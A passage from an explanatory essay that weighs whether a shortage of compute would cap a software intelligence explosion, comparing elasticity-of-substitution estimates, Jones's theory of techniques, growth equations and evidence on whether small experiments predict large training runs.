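The factor of two is a reasonable summary of the data. Raval found that in the median manufacturing industry of 1987, the ratio of capital costs to labor costs was 2.1 times as high at the 75th-percentile plant as at the 25th, and 5.7 times as high at the 90th as at the 10th. But most of this variation cannot be a response to wages, because at an elasticity of 0.4, even a doubling of wages would lead a plant to use only about a third more capital per worker. In American R&D, capital grew by 3.4% a year and labor by 2.1% between 1968 and 2019, according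 to Growiec and colleagues. The ratio of capital to labor therefore roughly doubled over that half century, whereas automating research with a fixed number of chips would lower it.

Over such a small range, very different formulas make nearly the same predictions. With equal weights, doubling labor makes research 41% faster under Cobb-Douglas and 38% faster at ρ = −0.4. Few economists could measure research output precisely enough to tell these apart. With a thousand times the labor, research would be 32 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas but only 5 times as fast at ρ = −0.4.

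Economists who estimate an elasticity need not assume that it stays constant over such a large range. Oberfield and Raval define theirs as the response of the capital-labor ratio to a small change in relative prices, and they neither assume nor derive a formula for manufacturing as a whole. In a CES formula with equal weights, the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 in twenty years would lower the maximum speed from about 6 to about 2. Davidson adds that economists use the CES function for its convenient theoretical properties, and knows of little empirical justification for its exact form. Whitfill, an economist who later helped estimate the elasticity for AI companies, agreed in an online discussion that it might not be constant and that this is a problem for predictions over many orders of magnitude.

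None of this shows that the real ceiling is higher than the formula predicts. Labor might replace compute easily at first, as researchers fix wasteful experiments, but hardly at all after that, so an elasticity measured near today's ratio would overstate the chance of an explosion. Or there might be a slow, labor-intensive substitute for experiments that nobody uses today because labor is too expensive. It wouldn't affect the results of a factory survey, but with millions of automated researchers it could remove the ceiling.

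Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, even though computing power grew enormously. They take this as evidence of an elasticity of substitution below 1, and they use 0.5 between tasks in their model.

The size of the fall supports a less pessimistic reading. In a CES formula, the ratio of two inputs' income shares is proportional to the ratio of their effective quantities raised to the power ρ. If computing grew a thousandfold relative to everything else over the period, computers' share would have dropped below 0.3% at ρ = −0.4. Under the same assumption, the actual fall fits a ρ of about −0.05, which is within Davidson's range. But businesses also found many new uses for computers in those years, which would have kept the share up even if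 computing was a poor substitute for other inputs in each use. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital and labor substitute for each other more easily once firms can change which tasks they automate. Whether an AI lab could make such changes quickly is a separate question.

### Whether a poor comparison is better than none

Erdil and Barnett, who called their own evidence low-quality, argued only that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy and that forecasters should take this into account. Anyone who rejects the comparison still has to assume some value for the substitution parameter. Eth and Davidson had assumed Cobb-Douglas, which both meta-analyses reject. Davidson's later range of −0.2 to 0 depends heavily on Davidson's judgments, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, about how fast software could possibly improve.

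The comparison is also less arbitrary because elasticities below 1 are not limited to factories. Knoblach and colleagues found that most estimates for individual industries did not differ significantly from their estimate for the whole economy, and Growiec and colleagues got a similar value for R&D in their preferred models. Several known errors also make labor and capital look easier to substitute than they are. Publication bias has this effect, and skill differences could have it in the data on local wages. Davidson is right that measurement problems should make people less confident in these estimates, but those problems alone are not a reason to expect a higher elasticity in AI research, so Davidson's case for one depends on the arguments specific to AI.

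A particular number is much harder to defend. The skeptics' conclusion requires more than an elasticity below 1, because an elasticity of 0.7 implies a maximum speed of 5, while 0.87 implies about 100. The economy-wide studies do not settle which value is closer, even for the economy they describe. Ho and Whitfill argue that the whole debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Data from AI companies would be more relevant, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates the elasticity at 2.58 or −0.10 depending on the model, a wider range than the table's.

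## Short-run and long-run substitution: would labs reorganize?

Suppose a factory suddenly has twice as many workers but no new machines. At first the workers get in each other's way, and output rises only a little. Over time managers find better uses for them, perhaps by running the machines through the night or moving some of the machines' work to people. Davidson gives a shorter version of this example in the forum edition of the Forethought note.

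The short-run elasticity of substitution describes how well one input replaces another while methods stay the same. The long-run elasticity also includes the effect of changing the methods, so it is normally higher. Davidson argues that most published estimates cover the short run, typically how output responds within a year, and that estimates over longer periods are higher. If so, a figure like 0.7 might apply to an AI lab only until it reorganized around its new workers.

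### Jones's theory of techniques

Davidson's argument draws on a theory by the growth economist Charles Jones. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003), Jones notes that American income per person had grown at a steady rate for about 125 years, while computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper. According to a standard theorem, growth can stay steady only if technology improves labor alone or if the production function is Cobb-Douglas. Cheaper equipment suggested that technology was improving capital too, which left Cobb-Douglas as the only option. But Cobb-Douglas implies an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1, and most estimates were lower. Jones proposed that the production function is Cobb-Douglas in the long run and that the lower estimates describe the short run.

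In the theory, a technique is like a recipe with fixed proportions. A delivery company might need one driver for each truck, and a second driver without a truck would add nothing. For technique i, output is

Y = min(b_i K, a_i L)

Here K is capital, L is labor, and a_i and b_i are the most that one worker and one unit of capital can produce with technique i. Within a technique, capital and labor can't replace each other. But a company that knows many techniques can choose one that suits its mix of capital and labor. If it has many workers and few machines, it needs a high b and can accept a low a.

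Jones treats discovery as drawing balls from a hat, each with a value of a and a value of b written on it. Both values follow Pareto distributions, in which high values are rare but there is no upper limit. The chance that a exceeds some level x is proportional to x^(−p), and the chance that b exceeds it is proportional to x^(−q). Jones also assumes that the two values are independent. As the number of known techniques grows, the best output a company can achieve approaches

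Y ∝ K^(q/(p+q)) × L^(p/(p+q))

which is a Cobb-Douglas function. The reason is that in a Pareto distribution, doubling a makes a technique rarer by the same factor, 2^p, wherever one starts, and doubling b makes it rarer by 2^q. Companies can therefore always give up a certain percentage of output per worker for a fixed percentage of output per machine, which is what an elasticity of 1 requires. When Jones simulated 300 techniques with p = 4 and q = 2, the theory predicted an exponent of 0.333 on capital, and the simulation gave 0.336.

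The published version, Jones (2005), *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, defends the Pareto assumption with the economist Samuel Kortum's result that models in which research is a search among random ideas need Pareto distributions to produce steady growth. The independence assumption has less support. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, objects that Jones gives no reason for it and that no data exist on how the two values are related.

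Growiec allowed a correlation between how well a technique uses labor and how well it uses capital, and found that the long-run function could then be a CES function with an elasticity other than 1. If techniques that use labor well also tend to use capital well, the elasticity is below 1 and output again has a ceiling. If they tend to use capital poorly, the elasticity is above 1. In Growiec's formulas, with fixed-proportion techniques and p = q = 2, a rank correlation of only about 0.05 lowers ρ from 0 to −0.2, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range for AI research.

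### What a reorganized lab could gain

Davidson applies the theory to a lab that suddenly has millions of AI researchers. At first progress would speed up only modestly, as the skeptics expect. Then the lab would find research methods suited to abundant labor and scarce chips. In the wider economy this kind of change takes years or decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI workers might complete it in "days or weeks". The short run might be so brief that an outside observer would hardly notice it and would measure a ρ close to 0. The Forethought note therefore recommends taking values very close to 0 as seriously as the published estimates.

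With a thousand times as much labor and equal weights on labor and compute, raising ρ from −0.4 to 0 would increase the pace of progress from about 5 to about 32 times today's.

One cause of slow adjustment in factories hardly applies to AI labs. Jones discusses models in which a company can choose how many workers a machine will need before building it but not afterward, so the company has to wait for its old machines to wear out. A lab can move the same chips from one kind of experiment to another within a day.

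Even so, an elasticity of 1 would not guarantee a large gain. The exponents in Jones's long-run function depend on which techniques are harder to find. If compute-saving methods are much rarer than labor-saving ones, compute has a high exponent. With p = 1 and q = 4, for example, the exponent on compute is 0.8, and a thousand times as much labor makes progress only 4 times as fast. With equal weights, the skeptics' formula allows a larger speedup than that.

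The Cobb-Douglas result also holds only as the number of techniques approaches infinity. With any finite number, output cannot exceed K times the highest b found so far, however many workers there are. A lab would therefore always have a maximum speed, and reorganizing would mean raising it by finding techniques that make better use of chips. With q = 2, doubling the maximum takes four times as many techniques. In Jones's main simulation, q is 2.5 and the number of techniques grows by about 10% a year, so the maximum doubles roughly every 17 years, and AI workers would have to find techniques far faster than that.

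### Whether one compute-light route is enough

Davidson lists his arguments in roughly increasing order of importance, ending with the argument that AI can improve in several ways. In a CES function with negative ρ, the scarcest input limits research output. But a lab might need only one successful route to superintelligence. It could extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better scaffolding around existing models, or set up a "data flywheel", in which AI systems help produce the data that trains their successors. Each route would have its own ρ, and the lab would choose the route with the most favorable one. According to Davidson, a compute shortage stops an explosion only if it blocks every route.

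A route that looks poor today could become the best one as labor grows. Suppose a lab's main route has a ρ of −0.4, which limits progress to about 6 times today's pace however much labor it adds. A second route follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, but with today's labor it would yield only a tenth of today's pace. With about 2,600 times as much labor, the second route would overtake the first, and with 100,000 times as much it would reach 32 times today's pace.

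To refute the argument, skeptics would have to show that every route needs more chips, which would be hard. But the argument also requires at least one route to continue through many doublings of software efficiency, and some of Davidson's examples may not. Engineers have to run a model on many tasks to find out whether new scaffolding helps, and that uses inference compute. A data flywheel uses compute both to generate data and to train on them. The routes may also depend on each other. If scaffolding can only bring out abilities that the underlying model already has, progress on scaffolding alone will eventually stop.

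### Computing experiments by hand

Davidson also gives an extreme example, which he tentatively credits to Greenblatt. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, so infinitely many AI workers could do the arithmetic in their heads and simulate any experiment without using research compute. Labor could then replace compute completely, so a formula with negative ρ must be wrong in the limit of infinite labor.

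This example shows that a ceiling is not logically necessary. Davidson accepts that the method would not work in practice, and AI workers face a further problem because they run on chips themselves. A language model performs billions of operations to produce a single word, so multiplying two numbers "by hand" takes it vastly more computing power than multiplying them directly on a chip. A lab with a fixed number of chips would lose compute by simulating experiments this way. The example works for labor that needs no chips, such as a very large number of people calculating with pencils.

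A less extreme but more important possibility is that researchers could predict how an experiment will turn out without running it, or at least rule out experiments that will obviously fail. Doing so takes much less thought than simulating every operation, and it saves chips.

### Whether estimates rise over longer periods

Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.7, from Oberfield and Raval, is already a long-run estimate in one sense, because it is based on regional wage gaps that had lasted long enough for plants to adapt. The economy-wide range from Knoblach and colleagues is also a long-run estimate, and all of it is below 1.

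Some studies find elasticities near 1, but this may not be because they cover a longer time span. Jones cites the economist Pol Antràs, who found that such estimates typically come from analyzing historical data without allowing for technological change, which biases the result toward 1. Jones argued for a long-run elasticity of 1 from the theorem about steady growth and described the direct estimates as inconclusive.

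Davidson could answer that comparisons between places include only techniques that already exist. American plants choose from much the same set of machines whether their labor is cheap or expensive. No plant has faced wages a thousand times lower than its competitors pay, so engineers have had little reason to invent methods suited to such low wages. Jones's long run includes new inventions of this kind, but Raval's comparison mostly leaves them out. That makes 0.7 a reasonable estimate for a lab that has switched to the best existing methods, but not for one that has had time to invent new ones.

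Some evidence also suggests that the elasticity depends on circumstances. The 2014 version of Oberfield and Raval's paper reports a substantially higher elasticity for manufacturing in less-developed countries than in the United States. Their elasticity depends partly on sales moving between plants, so a lab full of AI workers might resemble a country with abundant labor only if it could also shift between a wide mix of research methods.

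### What stable income shares show

Davidson calls Cobb-Douglas a good model of long-run growth. Economists have often supported this view by observing that capital's share of national income stays about the same. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, that share would stay constant no matter how much capital accumulated.

Jones thought the conventional wisdom that capital's share of income is stable was wrong. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, the share rose from about 32% to 40% between the early 1980s and the 1990s. In 22 of 35 American industries, it had a significant trend of at least a tenth of a percentage point a year. Between 1960 and 1996, it fell from 41% to 22% in motor vehicles and rose from 13% to 46% in leather. Jones attributes such movements to the short run. In the simulations, capital's share drifts down while companies keep one technique and jumps up when they adopt another,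 though Jones admits that this doesn't fully explain the data.

Even a perfectly stable share would not prove that the elasticity is 1. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, capital per worker doubles, and new technology makes each worker twice as effective. The ratio of capital to *effective* labor has not changed, so the income shares stay the same. Shares can therefore be stable with an elasticity below 1, as long as technology makes workers more effective at the same rate that capital per worker grows. Jones rejected this explanation in 2003 because equipment was getting better and cheaper, and because there seemed to be no good reason for technology to improve labor alone.

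Later work by Jones has made it more plausible. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, technology has raised the effectiveness of labor by 2.3% a year and lowered that of capital by 1.0% a year. The decline for capital seems surprising given how much computers have improved. They attribute it to automation, which spreads the available machines over more tasks.

### Weak links between tasks

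Jones and Tonetti model the economy as many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The tasks are strong complements, so slow ones, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", hold up the rest. The March 2026 version of their paper lowers the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 0.3, from 0.5 in the January version. Companies can also move a task from people to machines once machines can do it more cheaply.

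This switching is the model's equivalent of reorganizing. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had kept machines on the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with the machines improving just as fast. That supports Davidson's view that an elasticity measured with fixed methods can badly underestimate what adaptation achieves. But the adaptation was slow, with the share of tasks done by machines rising from about a third in 1950 to about four-fifths in 2023.

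These results depend on a rough measurement, because the estimates of which tasks industries had automated, and when, came from ChatGPT. With an elasticity of 0.3, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

The model's forecasts are mostly gradual. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

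*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in 2040 at 30% or more, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest recent scenario, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation.

The slow forecasts are weak evidence about AI labs, because the scarce input in them is human labor. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of work people must still do, but the dispute over a software intelligence explosion is about what happens after AI has taken over such work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task, but they also assume that companies can keep building more machines, which a lab with a fixed number of chips could not do.

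The logic of weak links applies to AI research better than the forecasts do. The model's formula for the gain from unlimited output on some tasks matches the formula for maximum research speed, with those tasks' share of costs in place of the weight on labor. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, unlimited automation of a third of the American economy, their rough figure for all cognitive work, would raise output by only 18%. That calculation assumes a fixed division of tasks, and the result is very different if the division can change.

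If chips do half of a lab's research tasks and labor does the other half, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, unlimited labor would make research at most 1.35 times as fast as today. If researchers learned to do four-fifths of the chips' tasks themselves, the chips would be left with a tenth of the total. Concentrating all the chips on that tenth would raise the maximum to about 13 times today's speed, even with the tasks just as complementary as before. Reorganization could therefore allow a large speedup even under a very pessimistic elasticity. But machines have usually taken over work from people, and the economic record contains few examples of the reverse, which this lab would need in order to replace computation with thought.

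We also cannot tell from the record where such a process ends. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income goes to 100%. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, it goes to zero. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero without reaching it, capital's share stays near 36%, and the economy behaves much as it would under a Cobb-Douglas function. At the pace of improvement typical of private business, all three futures look the same for the next 75 years. By analogy, a lab could reorganize successfully for a long time and still reach a small set of experiments that no amount of thinking could replace.

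### Whether new research methods need experiments

In Jones's simulations, new techniques arrive at a fixed rate whatever companies do, but an AI lab would have to discover its own research methods, and some of those discoveries would require the chips it is short of. Suppose AI workers invent a way to predict the results of large training runs from tiny ones. To test it, they would have to compare its predictions with actual large runs, which can take months no matter how quickly the researchers think.

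Other changes would need little or no testing. Several researchers could review every experiment before it runs, which labs rarely do now because researchers' time is expensive. Engineers could rewrite code so that the same experiment finishes sooner, and check the speedup with a short trial. Davidson's "days or weeks" is believable for known methods like these, but much less so for methods that only large experiments can confirm.

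In Jones's model, it matters a lot whether AI workers can find good techniques by thought alone. Suppose instead that a lab finds new techniques in proportion to the total research it completes, and that a shortage of chips already limits that total. With q = 2, the lab's maximum speed would then rise by the same amount every month, not by the same percentage, so reorganization would help steadily but wouldn't cause an explosion by itself. If thought alone were enough, the maximum would rise faster as the number of AI workers grew, and Davidson's argument would be much stronger.

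A commenter on the forum edition of the Forethought note doubted that thought would be enough. The commenter argued that researchers learn which experiments are worth running by working with frontier experiments, and that their judgment goes out of date as the frontier moves. The reply was that AI workers can pool what they learn. If a step forward takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see ten of them, while every AI worker could learn from all 1,000. The commenter answered that people in the same company also learn from one another's experiments, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. Pooling would help a lab learn more from each experiment, but the lab would still have to run all 1,000.

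## Whether better software also relieves the shortage of compute

Better software could reduce the number of chips needed for those 1,000 experiments, because a more efficient algorithm trains an equally good model with less computation. In the note for Forethought, Davidson argues that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson thinks this "completely pulls the rug out" from under the skeptics, who assume that one essential input stays fixed while labor grows. In their earlier report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson had named more efficient algorithms as a possible way around the bottleneck.

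Davidson anticipates the reply that perhaps only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those whose size is a meaningful fraction, such as 1%, of the largest training runs of the day. These experiments grow along with the frontier, so better software may not make them more plentiful. The prospects for an explosion on fixed hardware then depend on whether the scarce resource is chips, experiments of any size, or near-frontier experiments.

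### The growth equation

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* models software progress with one equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is software efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it increases. F is research effort, which depends on research compute K and cognitive labor L through the CES formula, and θ sets the overall pace. As before, λ reflects how well researchers can work in parallel, and φ how past progress affects new progress. At λ = 0.7, doubling effort produces only about 62% more progress. If φ is 1, a given effort always improves software by the same percentage. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. At φ = 0.5, the same effort improves software at a tenth of the original percentage rate once software is a hundred times better.

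After AI has taken over the research, labor depends on software efficiency too:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when A is 1. Whitfill and Wu hold the human workforce and all the chips fixed, so only A changes. In the long run, dA/dt becomes proportional to A^p for some power p. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity in a finite time in the model. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls.

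The value of p depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the table, γ is the weight on compute (α in Davidson's formula), and the last column uses φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5.

| Elasticity | Research effort in the long run | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | reaches a ceiling | φ > 1 | 0.5, no explosion |
| σ = 1 | grows as A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, no explosion |
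| σ > 1 | grows as A | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosion |

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. With σ above 1, each doubling in the example eventually takes 13% less time than the one before. At that rate, ten doublings would take less than six months, and infinitely many would take less than eight. With σ equal to 1, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last, and ten would take about 17 months. With σ below 1 and research effort already at its ceiling, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and ten would take more than six years.

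The conditions describe the very long run, so they can mislead when σ is close to 1. At σ = 0.99, research effort has a ceiling, but with equal weights that ceiling is 2^99 times today's effort, too high to ever constrain a lab. With σ slightly above 1, the model behaves much like Cobb-Douglas at first, and the acceleration begins only after labor has grown enormously.

The same conditions can be written in terms of the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ). When φ is below 1, φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to r > 1. In the example, r is 1.4. Under Cobb-Douglas, compute's weight, γ, reduces the effective returns to (1−γ) × r, or 0.7. The same formula explains the reduction to a third in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, where compute has a weight of two-thirds.

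### If experiments get cheaper too

In this equation, K is a number of chips. After Whitfill and Wu posted an early version online in June 2025, a participant in the discussion objected that better software improves both inputs. If software efficiency doubles, a lab has twice as many AI researchers and can also run twice as many experiments. Ignoring the human researchers, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(A × K, A × K_inf / c)^λ

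The CES formula has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. The factor A can therefore come outside the formula:

F(A × K, A × K_inf / c) = A × F(K, K_inf / c)

The remaining term is a fixed number of chips, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+λ). An explosion happens if φ + λ is above 1, whatever the elasticity of substitution. In the example, the sum is 1.2, so software progress accelerates even if compute and labor are very strong complements.

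How easily one input can substitute for the other stops mattering because both grow at the same rate. A lab with ten AI researchers for every experiment still has ten after both have doubled, so neither becomes scarcer relative to the other. The elasticity of substitution still determines how much the lab gains at the start, when automation adds labor without adding experiments. At ρ = −0.4, a thousand times as much labor raises research effort to about 5 times today's level. But if software then became a thousand times more efficient, effort would rise to about 5,000 times today's level. The ceilings in Davidson's table would rise along with software efficiency.

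Whitfill and Wu accepted the argument, provided that the same improvements help both AI researchers and experiments, an assumption they thought fairly reasonable. Their August 2025 paper nevertheless keeps the three original conditions, which measure compute by the number of chips.

Better software may not relieve the shortage of compute for experiments, because AI systems that do research mainly use inference, while experiments mainly use training. For example, multi-query attention reduces the memory a language model needs, which is valuable when running a large model, but Josephson estimates that it gives no gain in training (1x). A lab that made many such discoveries would be able to run more AI researchers but not more training experiments.

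The online discussion also covered this case by giving each kind of efficiency its own value of φ. If experiments and labor are complements, the slower-growing one limits research, and an explosion requires φ + λ above 1 for both (unless φ alone is above 1 for labor). Suppose φ is 0.5 for the efficiency of AI researchers and 0.2 for the efficiency of experiments, with λ at 0.7. The sums are 1.2 and 0.9, so complementary inputs prevent an explosion. If σ were above 1, the first sum would be enough. The elasticity therefore matters again if one kind of software can improve much further than the other. The difference might shrink if researchers spend more of their experimental compute on generating data with models, because that is inference too.

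A similar problem can arise within a single kind of efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, then even cutting that one's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some processes are also close to their limits. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, producing "growth spurts" that may not last.

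### If only near-frontier experiments count

Whitfill and Wu's second model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x × K_res / K_tra

K_res is research compute and K_tra is the compute for frontier training. Their ratio is the number of full-size training runs that could be done with the research compute. The factor x is how many times smaller than a frontier training run an experiment can be while still letting researchers extrapolate reliably to the frontier. If experiments a thousandth of the size are enough, x is 1,000. Davidson's definition uses experiments at 1% of frontier size, so x is 100.

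Better software does not increase E in this model, because it makes research compute and frontier training more effective by the same factor, so A cancels out of the ratio. Suppose a lab divides its chips equally between research and frontier training, and so can run 100 experiments at 1% of frontier size. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab will use the same training chips to build a better model. An experiment at 1% of that run still takes as many chips as before, so the lab can still run only 100. The number of AI researchers doubles without any increase in the number of useful experiments. The original three conditions then apply again, and in the example, complementary inputs still prevent an explosion.

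Whitfill and Wu tentatively suggested in the discussion that a lab could instead use each software improvement to train a model of the same ability with fewer chips. If efficiency doubled, the frontier model and an experiment at 1% of its size would each need half as many chips, so the lab could run 200 experiments instead of 100. E would then grow in proportion to A, and the condition would again be φ + λ > 1. The lab would first have an explosion in the number of AI researchers it could run. Later it could use them to develop superintelligence, or use its efficient algorithms in a much larger training run.

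This works only "for a while", as the participant who raised the original objection acknowledged, and it postpones the problem of large experiments. Suppose the lab improves software a thousandfold with the frontier frozen, so that it can run 100,000 near-frontier experiments instead of 100. When it uses all its training chips for a new model, the frontier moves up a thousandfold at once, and the number of near-frontier experiments falls back to 100. All the lab's earlier evidence comes from far smaller models. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms suited to OpenAI's GPT-2 might be bad for its much larger successor GPT-4, and a thousandfold jump would carry a similar risk.

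A lab could also put some of its gains into better models and some into experiments that use less compute. If the inputs are complementary, then with the example's values, progress accelerates if E grows more than 71% as fast as software efficiency. For every tenfold improvement in software, the lab would need slightly more than five times as many near-frontier experiments, so it could increase the effective size of its frontier model a little less than twofold.

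Better extrapolation could also ease the shortage. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so the conditions are the same whether it is 100 or 1,000, but x would rise if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments. A lab that put all its software gains into better models would need x to rise about fivefold for each tenfold improvement. Researchers who now rely on experiments at 1% of frontier size would have to rely on experiments at 0.2% after the first tenfold improvement and 0.04% after the second.

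### Ten years of larger training runs

Davidson's main objection to the near-frontier model is that algorithmic progress would already have slowed if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck. Over the preceding decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

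A commenter on the note answered that the number of experiments each company can run may not have fallen. If OpenAI now spends $100 million on training a model instead of $1 million, it can also use half as much compute for experiments as for training, enough for 500 experiments at 0.1% of the model's size. The industry's total could still have fallen, and the commenter acknowledged that companies share less information about their experiments than they used to. Davidson replied, without much confidence, that labs had increased their largest training runs faster than their supply of chips. In 2015, a lab's largest run would have taken far less than 10% of its compute, but Davidson thought this was no longer true.

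Spending data from OpenAI suggests a smaller change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the company's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. With that split, the company could have run about 900 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as all its final runs combined. In an earlier online exchange, someone said that research compute was growing fourfold a year. Davidson replied that the size of near-frontier experiments had grown by a similar amount, which would have left their number roughly constant.

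A roughly constant number of near-frontier experiments is much easier to reconcile with the skeptics' model than a sharp fall. It also weakens Greenblatt's argument that compute has outgrown labor by too much for the CES formula to hold. By Greenblatt's figures, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labor by only three or four. But if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, it hardly grew. Davidson guessed that labor had grown about a hundredfold over ten years, or tenfold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work.

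A tenfold change is small enough for the formula to fit. After that change, at ρ = −0.4 and starting from equal weights, 10% more experiments would raise research effort by about 7%, and 10% more labor would raise it by about 3%. Experiments would be the tighter constraint, but more labor would still help. Davidson called this outcome "roughly realistic".

### What small experiments can show

Researchers can keep reducing the size of their experiments only if small ones predict the results of large training runs. In 2025, Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago studied this by reviewing successive generations of language models and dividing the improvements into two groups. A compute-independent improvement helps both small and large models. A compute-dependent improvement helps when compute is plentiful but does little for a small model, or even harms it.

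They then tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, roughly a ninth of the original's size. Three compute-independent improvements together cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.5. These were layer normalization, which stabilizes the numbers inside a network; RoPE, a method of representing word order; and FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out part of the calculation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the team's preprint, reports that the compute-dependent improvements at best made no difference to the small model. Yet the most important of them, the transformer, reduces compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, according to estimates Josephson cites.

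Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The tests support this only in part. The team tested the improvements at only one model size, so its evidence that their value grows with scale comes from the published literature. Training performance is also a poor test of multi-query attention, whose main benefit is saving memory. Nearly all the compute-dependent improvements the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, so they amount to almost a single example.

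Josephson replies to Davidson that "small" experiments have grown. A leading lab might test an idea on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is small compared with training GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and probably enough to identify most promising ideas. On this view, labs kept making progress because their small experiments kept getting larger, and a lab with a fixed number of chips could not keep enlarging them.

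In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the value of improvements changes with scale. They first removed individual features from a small transformer to see how much more compute it needed without them. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

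Gundlach and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extended the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023, the early transformer's advantage reached 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Together, these two changes contributed 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold improvement they could account for.

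The study used only small experiments, so it does not show that researchers have to run large ones. Its largest transformer had about 29 million parameters. The advantage at large scale appeared as a steeper trend among small models, and the trend implied a 77-fold saving at 2017 levels of compute, not far from an earlier estimate of 60-fold. Researchers in 2017 could in principle have discovered much of the transformer's promise by training a series of small models and extending the line. Davidson's hope of extrapolating from ever smaller experiments is therefore plausible.

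Small experiments can be a misleading guide to how larger models should be trained. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used a series of experiments to work out how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data, and recommended spending relatively little of any increase on data. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that the two should grow equally. Later researchers traced the earlier error partly to the small size of the models, along with mistakes in counting parameters and setting up the training. The two rules gave similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but diverged at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might perform worse than their rivals at small scale but better at large scale, so a lab that screened its ideas with small experiments would probably discard them.

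Their results also offer an answer to Davidson's historical objection. By a widely used estimate, language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the growth equation, a steady rise in efficiency by a factor of A requires research effort to grow by a factor of A^(1/r). At the example's r of 1.4, effort would have had to grow more than 1,200-fold. With a constant number of near-frontier experiments and a hundredfold increase in labor, it could not have grown more than a hundredfold at any elasticity. Either the near-frontier model is wrong, or the 22,000-fold figure includes gains that did not come from additional research.

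Algorithms may have improved less than measured efficiency suggests, because measured efficiency also rises when labs use the transformer in larger training runs. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold. If r = 1.4, research effort would have had to grow only about 8.5-fold to produce that improvement. A hundredfold increase in labor, with the number of experiments held constant, would raise research effort tenfold under Cobb-Douglas and about fourfold at ρ = −0.4. The near-frontier model could then fit the history reasonably well, though r = 1.4 is only an example and a lower value would require more effort.

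This evidence makes the plan to freeze the frontier look harder. A lab following it trains models of the same ability with fewer and fewer chips, moving toward the small scales where the transformer's advantage is weakest. The lab would depend on improvements that work at any scale, which labs may so far have had little reason to look for. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all known improvements since 2012, including better data, reduce the compute needed at small scale by less than a factor of 100.

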